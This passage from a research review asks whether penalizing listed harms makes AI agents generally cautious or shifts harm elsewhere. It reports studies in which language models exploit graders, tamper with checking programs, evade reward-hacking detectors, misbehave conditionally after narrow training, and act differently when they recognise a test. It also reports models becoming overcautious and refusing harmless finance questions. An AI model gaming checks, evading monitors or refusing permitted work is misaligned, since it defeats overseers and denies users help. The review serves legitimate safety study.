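That omission matters because the penalized agent is more active. Suppose each productive action has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that no rule covers, whichever agent takes it. The penalized agent takes about 134 productive actions per completed task and the other about 33, so unlisted accidents would rise from about 0.3 to 1.3 per completed task. Harm would shift to unlisted hazards because the agent does more, even if it exploited no loophole. The penalized agent may instead have become more careful with every command, and we would need to count unlisted accidents to tell which happened.

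The work also needs independent replication. Li works for Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. According to the acknowledgments, a coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing, while the authors directed and reviewed its work.

### Penalties that teach inaction

A penalty can also make an agent useless. Li and Shi trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove mathematical theorems, penalizing each step that the proof checker rejected and giving no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Under this scheme, an agent that attempts nothing earns the best possible score because it makes no errors.

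Keeping a task reward doesn't always prevent this. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail to earn the task reward, and their penalties are 0, −1, −1 and −2. The average is −1, so training reinforces the attempt with no penalty, which may be the one that did least. The task reward can't offset this effect until at least one attempt succeeds.

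Li and Shi saw a similar collapse in simulated airline customer service. Generic rules, such as confirming something before making a risky call, had little to do with whether the agent gave customers what they wanted, and the agent soon stopped making the risky calls. Rules from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented the collapse because following them was part of doing the job. Even then, the agent did no better on average than one trained on the task reward alone.

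They recommend pairing each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative and starting with a few demonstrations of that alternative, like those Osei gave the cleaning robot.

A learned judge could penalize harms that a fixed list omits. In another customer-service experiment, Li and Shi compared fixed rules with a judge that was a copy of the agent's own model. The judge caught every violation, but about 6 percent of the violations it flagged weren't real. Agents trained on its judgments completed no tasks, while agents trained on the fixed rules completed a third on average, with large differences between the three runs. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false positives. The judge looked only for violations of the same rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether a broader judge would reduce unlisted harm.

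### Removing an option instead of penalizing it

Designers can also take an option away, as the tokamak researchers did when they stopped their controller from using the unsuitable coils. The delivery robot's owners could put barriers around the exit doors.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested this approach on 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The DeepSeek comparison that Ulurmak and Kurban cite comes from this benchmark. The models worked on tasks such as cleaning data, analyzing logs and speeding up programs, which they could finish honestly or by taking a shortcut, such as skipping a required check. Thaman then hardened the environment by removing files that the task did not require, varying intermediate results, putting the grader out of reach, and verifying each step.

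Together, the four measures cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success was 83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after, a difference that chance could easily produce. (The 13 models' headline exploit rates average about 4.6 percent, so the hardening experiment probably used a different mix of tasks.)

Each measure alone lowered the exploit rate only to between 3.8 and 5.2 percent. If models that lost one shortcut had mostly switched to another, each measure alone would have achieved little and the four together much more. But the four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the combined measures lowered the rate by 5.7. Many exploits must therefore have been preventable by more than one measure, and large-scale switching looks unlikely. Overlap between the measures could still hide some switching, and Thaman does not break down the remaining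 exploits by type. His detection rules cover only six known categories, so he treats the rates as lower bounds.

The models did not train in the hardened environment. Each had 15 minutes per task to find a new shortcut, whereas a model in training could try thousands of times and keep whatever worked. The results are good evidence that removing options helps at the time of use, but they don't show how long the benefit would last under further training.

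A penalty leaves the option available and makes it expensive. If an exploit gains the agent g points and a detector catches it with probability p, the exploit still pays on average whenever:

g > pλ

Removing an option doesn't depend on the gain, the detector or the penalty weight. It also prevents training from rewarding undetected uses of the exploit, because the agent can't carry it out. But removal teaches the agent nothing about why the option is bad. A robot that has trained only with barriers around the exits may block them in a building without barriers, while a penalized robot may have learned to keep away. Neither removing an option nor penalizing it deals with neighboring options.

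Models also exploit shortcuts more often when honest work takes more steps. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, and the median number of steps in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8 and 1.2 percent on the harder ones. Increases that small could be chance for a single model, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13. Providing a harmless option that works well is therefore a safeguard, whether designers remove shortcuts or penalize them.

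### Penalizing detected exploits

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let a wrong answer pass the tests. They ran every experiment with ten different seeds and compared the results with those of models trained on the same problems without the flaw.

Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. Suppose a detector judges each answer correctly with probability a, its errors are random, and a flagged answer loses 3 points. If an honest attempt solves the problem with probability s, the expected scores are:

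Exploit: 3.5 − 3a

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and s = 0.35, the exploit earns 0.8 and the honest attempt 1.25, which match the paper's figures. The two are equal when a = 1 − s/2. If a model solves 35 percent of the problems honestly, the detector must be right more than 82.5 percent of the time for the honest attempt to earn more. If it solves only 12 percent, the detector must be right more than 94 percent of the time. This may be one reason exploitation fell when the researchers added easier problems to the training set, both with and without a detector.

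Random errors are a favorable assumption, and the researchers also tested two realistic detectors. One read the model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model that judged the answers. Most runs penalized by either detector still ended in exploitation, and honest performance stayed well below that of the model trained without the flaw. Artificial detectors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate at the start, so a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training.

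The model usually kept exploiting the same flaw in forms that the detectors were less likely to flag, rather than switching to a different exploit. Its new strategy therefore stayed very close to the penalized one. Interventions that gave the model more information about what the detector flagged suppressed more exploitation but also led to more evasion. In some runs, the model moved toward evading a detector even though exploitation never took hold, so a low exploit rate did not guarantee that the detector was still reliable.

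These experiments measured use of the known flaw, honest performance and collapse into useless answers. They did not separately count other harms, so they can show that a penalty failed to stop the behavior it targeted, but not how it affected other harms.

Other results with the same model are more encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) reports results on the coding task and on a medical chat task, where the loophole was to agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion. On both tasks, the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in exploitation. However, results varied between runs, and imperfect detectors remained a problem.

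The later detector study applied its lessons to medical chat and to a biography-writing task, in which the loophole was to add many facts at the expense of accuracy. A conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that better detectors cut the share of runs with exploitation from 70–100 percent to zero. The newer version claims only that some interventions brought exploitation back to its level before training. Careful design can evidently make penalties work against a known exploit, but the results still depend on the task and the run.

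### Different exploits of the same task

A stronger test of displacement would penalize one exploit and count the others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that would suit this test. A model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and a small program checks its answer. The model can edit both the file that contains the problem and the checking program. The answer is simple arithmetic, so researchers can verify it separately and count every false success, however the model achieved it.

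The researchers first trained eight models directly on passing the check. Two learned to exploit it, while the other six improved at the arithmetic. One of those six, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved differently when it was first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which happened to cheat. After further training on passing the check, it exploited the task in 96 percent of its answers. Whether a model finds a loophole therefore depends on what it already tends to try, as well as on the rules.

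The form of the exploit also varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B always tampered with the checking program, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to exploit the task without seeing any examples, always changed the problem. A penalty for tampering with the checking program would have covered every exploit by the larger model and none by the smaller one. A designer who had observed only the larger model could easily have listed tampering as the only hazard and considered the list complete.

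Khalifa and colleagues used the true answer to measure exploitation, and the same measure could detect displacement. Researchers could penalize Qwen2.5-7B only for tampering with the checking program, then compare it with an unpenalized copy on the same problems. If the penalized copy solved more problems and had fewer false successes of any kind, the penalty would have made it more honest in general. If it began changing the problem instead, the count of false successes would include those cases even if nobody had thought to look for them.

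## Whether language models learn different harms together

In most experiments with penalized language models, researchers counted only the exploits or commands they had listed. They can also change how a model handles one kind of harm and then test the model on others. If a model uses the same internal parts for several harms, as the argument from learned concepts suggests, changing those parts should affect how it handles all of them.

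### Removing the weights behind one harm

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models need for writing harmful answers. They mainly studied three models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests: a Llama model with 8 billion weights and two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion.

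They began with 412 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The loss for such a pair is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability. For each weight W, they calculated:

score = W × (change in loss per unit increase in W)

The score approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Suppose W is 0.5 and the loss falls at a rate of 0.02 per unit increase in W. The score is −0.01, so setting W to zero would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative average scores do the most to support harmful answers.

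Some of those weights also support ordinary writing, so the researchers scored every weight again on harmless instructions and kept the ones that mattered most for those instructions. They set the remaining top-ranked weights, about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total, to zero. In the Llama model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of 8 billion weights.

An automated judge then rated the models' answers to new harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied in useful detail. The scores fell sharply in all three models, even when the researchers had disabled the models' refusals. The models' results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming changed little, but they became somewhat worse at following instructions.

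The researchers next tested whether different harms depend on the same weights. They chose weights using requests from one category and measured harmful answers in another, after discarding any request that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which is also a privacy violation. Removing the weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

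Two controls make the result more convincing. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the weights that supported factual recall made the models lose trivia knowledge and the ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate. The ability to write harmful answers was therefore easier to separate from a model's other abilities than factual knowledge was.

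In the earlier calculation, the categories in this experiment would count as nearly one group of harms, although a designer might have counted them as five.

### How alignment training changes the result

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples and preferences that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues call this later stage alignment training. To see when the separation appears, they used OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. For each version, they found the largest cut in harmfulness they could make without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than 10 percentage points.

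| Latest stage of training | Cut in harmfulness, refusals left in place | Cut in harmfulness, refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training on text | 47% | Not tested |
| Further training on text | 55% | Not tested |
| Training on longer texts | 78% | Not tested |
| Learning from example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

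The right-hand column separates the effect on refusals from the effect on the ability to write harmful answers. After the model was trained on example answers, removing weights worked mostly by making it refuse more often, so much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled refusals. After preference training, removing weights also damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers.

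Other models fit the same pattern. With refusals disabled, the cut was 97 percent in the Llama model but only 40 percent in a Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Among Qwen models, the separation was also clearer in the larger ones. However, successive versions of a model differ in more than their safety training, and Orgad and colleagues say identifying the cause would require a controlled experiment.

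If alignment training produces the shared weights, the result is weaker evidence about short hazard lists than it appears. Developers normally train models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, and this broad training may be why different harms depend on the same weights. Penalizing only malware might not make malware and hate speech share weights. The model's original safety training probably covered the test categories, even though the procedure that chose the weights did not use them.

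### Refusals of harmless requests

The altered models also became more cautious about harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues tested them on ordinary questions about personal finance, which is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. The Llama model refused 2.3 percent of these questions before the change and 70.1 percent after it. The share it answered at length fell from 86.4 to 12.1 percent. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14-billion-parameter model now began 73 percent of its answers with an apology.

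An evaluator who counted only harmful answers could mistake some of this for general caution. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the Llama model's long answers contains a damaging mistake, both before and after the change. Over 1,000 questions, the mistakes would fall from about nine to about one through inaction, because the model would give fewer long answers, each as risky as before.

Harmful answers also fell sharply when the models could not refuse, so refusal doesn't explain the main result. The models often produced incoherent or repetitive text instead of usable instructions. Even so, the finance questions show that models can become cautious about requests that resemble refused ones, including requests that developers want answered.

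### What removing weights does not show

Orgad and colleagues removed weights from the models rather than training them with penalties. A penalty for malware might change different weights from the ones they removed, for example by teaching the model to recognize the word "malware" and refuse. The ability to write malware would then remain, along with the ability to cause the other harms. Their method can show that two harms depend on the same weights, but not that training against one will change those weights.

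They also claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers. When they kept those weights and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working, because harmful answers also depend on general language ability. Models with those weights removed could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers, and training them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

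Another limit is that these experiments, unlike the model of substitutes, don't make hate speech more rewarding when malware becomes harder to write. They can therefore show how far caution might spread through shared weights, but not whether a language model trained to earn a return would replace one harm with another.

### Narrow training that spreads harm

Harmful behavior, like caution, can spread beyond the tasks a model was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to programming requests. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the new training examples contained no such behavior.

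Orgad and colleagues also looked for the weights that cause harmful training on one subject to produce misbehavior on others. They used models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They chose weights using one subject, removed them from the original model, then trained it on the bad examples. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but it misbehaved much less often on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one subject also reduced the spread of misbehavior from training on another.

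Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, so complying with a harmful request and misbehaving without one seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might still do unlisted harm while carrying out a harmless task.

The spread of misalignment can also depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20 percent of the recipes, the models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when the researchers changed a remark in a prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

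They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. One test asked general questions in the usual way, and the other asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a text string in Python.

| Model | Ordinary format, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
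| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

An evaluator who tested only the ordinary format would have concluded that the harmless examples had solved the problem. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Even after 10,000 conversations, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

These experiments show that bad behavior can spread widely from a narrow source, but they don't establish that penalizing a narrow behavior spreads caution equally well. The original models rarely misbehaved on the standard questions, so training had much more room to increase harm than to reduce it. The later conversations were meant to spread good behavior, but that behavior did not reliably extend to code-like prompts. If caution depends on context in the same way, a robot penalized for breaking vases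 in carpeted corridors might still drive carelessly on tiles.

### Penalizing exploits and measuring other harms

Learning to cheat on tasks can have the same effect as training on insecure code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that language models became emergently misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in the company's own training tasks.

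The Anthropic researchers, led by MacDiarmid, also tried penalizing the exploits during training, and other measures of misalignment stayed about as low as before. This is close to the comparison the question needs, because the exploits were the listed harm and the other misbehavior was unlisted. The unpenalized model did more unlisted harm than the penalized one, so the result favors the view that penalties make agents generally cautious.

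The penalty seems to have worked by preventing a new source of harm, and it did not make the model safer than it was at the start. It would not help a model that would never have learned the exploits. The result also depends on catching the exploits, which the imperfect detectors in the earlier experiments often failed to do. Undetected exploits might lead to other misbehavior while the listed harm appeared to be under control.

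MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave a misaligned model safety training that resembled ordinary chat. The model then behaved well in tests that looked like chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as an earlier case of the context effect they studied.

Another of Anthropic's remedies was inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly allow the exploit. The model still learns to exploit, but the behavior spreads less to other areas. One explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model something more general than cheating with permission does. In smaller experiments of their own, Dubiński and colleagues found that the remedy is incomplete. Instructions worded like the one used in training could trigger misbehavior, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models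 trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

The follow-up by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute covers training outside a company's production systems. A reply below their post concedes that misalignment was rare and the error bars were fairly wide, which makes it hard to conclude much from the experiments with inoculation prompting.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied more directly whether good behavior spreads. They trained two OpenAI models to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as hiding from a user that the model broke a rule. In tests across many settings unlike those used in training, covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear.

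The drop may have occurred because the trained models learned a general rule against covert action, or because they became better at recognizing tests. They mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be undergoing a test, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. The training also taught principles and the reasons for them, so it differs from penalizing each listed event.

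### Differences between models

Some models that can carry a behavior over to new problems don't do so unprompted. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13.

When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems, while Qwen exploited less than 5 percent. The tendency to use the new exploits had carried over much more strongly in GPT-OSS, even though the two models were about equally able to find them.

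In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, the preparation that led Qwen2.5-7B to exploit the task had much the same effect on Qwen3-8B, whose exploit rate reached 80 to 90 percent during training. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero. In EleutherAI's study, by contrast, a larger Qwen model resisted. A model's family therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it will generalize, and a result for one model on one task may not hold for another model or task.

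Khalifa and colleagues also report that models trained on the arithmetic task later cheated in other programming tests. Another language model judged whether each solution cheated, for instance by copying the expected answers into the program. As in EleutherAI's study, the researchers taught the models to use exploits, so the results don't show whether penalizing one exploit would reduce the others to the same degree.

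### Harms outside the modeled categories

Steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs but leaves its weights alone, offers another way to test how far caution reaches. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a steering method for seven categories of harm, including violence, drugs and privacy. For each category, they averaged the model's internal state over unsafe requests and over safe ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction from unsafe toward safe. When a new request resembles the unsafe examples, the method turns the model's internal state in that direction.

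They then tested Qwen3-8B on seven categories for which they had built no directions, such as animal abuse, misinformation and terrorism. The share of harmful requests the model handled safely rose only from 94.07 to 95.57 percent.

| Categories | Handled unsafely without steering | Handled unsafely with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven used to build the directions | 13.57% | 6.21% | 54% |
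| Seven left out | 5.93% | 4.43% | 25% |

In the test, the left-out categories improved slightly, with 21 fewer unsafe answers to 1,400 requests. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, so chance might explain it. Both versions received the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison would be more precise. The high starting score left little room for improvement, and the relative reduction in unsafe answers was still just under half of that for the seven original categories.

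As in Orgad and colleagues' work, the left-out harms were not necessarily new to the model. Qwen3-8B handled most of them safely before any steering, presumably because of its earlier safety training. The experiment shows how well the added directions carry over to these harms, but the directions might help less against a harm that nobody had considered at any stage.

The same paper shows that a single answer can be cautious about one harm but not another. One request involved both self-harm and violence. Answers produced with two of the competing steering methods first addressed the self-harm with supportive crisis guidance, but then gave dangerous information about firearms.

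A cruder steering method raised the share of harmful requests that a Llama model handled safely from 72.4 to 87.1 percent. But the model's score on 200 harmless prompts designed to reveal needless refusals fell from 94.5 to 85.0 percent, or from 11 failures to about 30. The seven-direction method scored 96.0 percent on those prompts and also did better on the harmful ones, so greater caution need not cause more needless refusals.

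### Lists and general principles

If penalties for particular harms reduce other harms unevenly, designers might teach a general principle instead. Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2023 with constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against written principles. They replaced a long list of principles with one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no particular interest in power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm, and the researchers concluded that both approaches have value.

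Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It says that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. It also says that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly can produce bad results when they no longer serve their purpose.

The constitution also argues that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than its designers intended. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help on emotional subjects, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't help the person, the model might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting people's needs. This is the same mechanism that causes emergent misalignment, but here the rule was meant to be safe. A penalty could therefore increase unlisted harm even if the model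 finds no loophole in it.

A general principle also has weaknesses. Here too, a model may learn a simpler rule that fits the same training examples. The principle also works only if the model recognizes the harmful cases, and in SocioHack the trained model failed to recognize most of its own exploits. Designers can't check whether a model follows a principle as easily as they can count broken vases. Anthropic accepts part of this argument and keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions in its constitution for the most serious harms, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

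The steering experiments by Wang and colleagues indirectly compare general and specific caution. In one version, they pooled all seven categories to build a single direction from unsafe to safe. In the full version, they kept seven directions and combined them according to the request. The figures are the share of harmful requests in those seven categories that each model handled safely.

| Model | No steering | One general direction | Seven specific directions |
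|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4% | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.4% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 88.0% | 93.8% |

The general direction provided about three quarters of the full gain on Llama but only about a fifth on Qwen3-8B. If each model represented all seven harms in the same way, one direction should have done nearly as well as seven. The specific directions did better on all three models, but the comparison included only harms they were built to cover. Wang and colleagues did not test the single direction on the seven left-out categories, where a general approach would have the best chance of outperforming a list.
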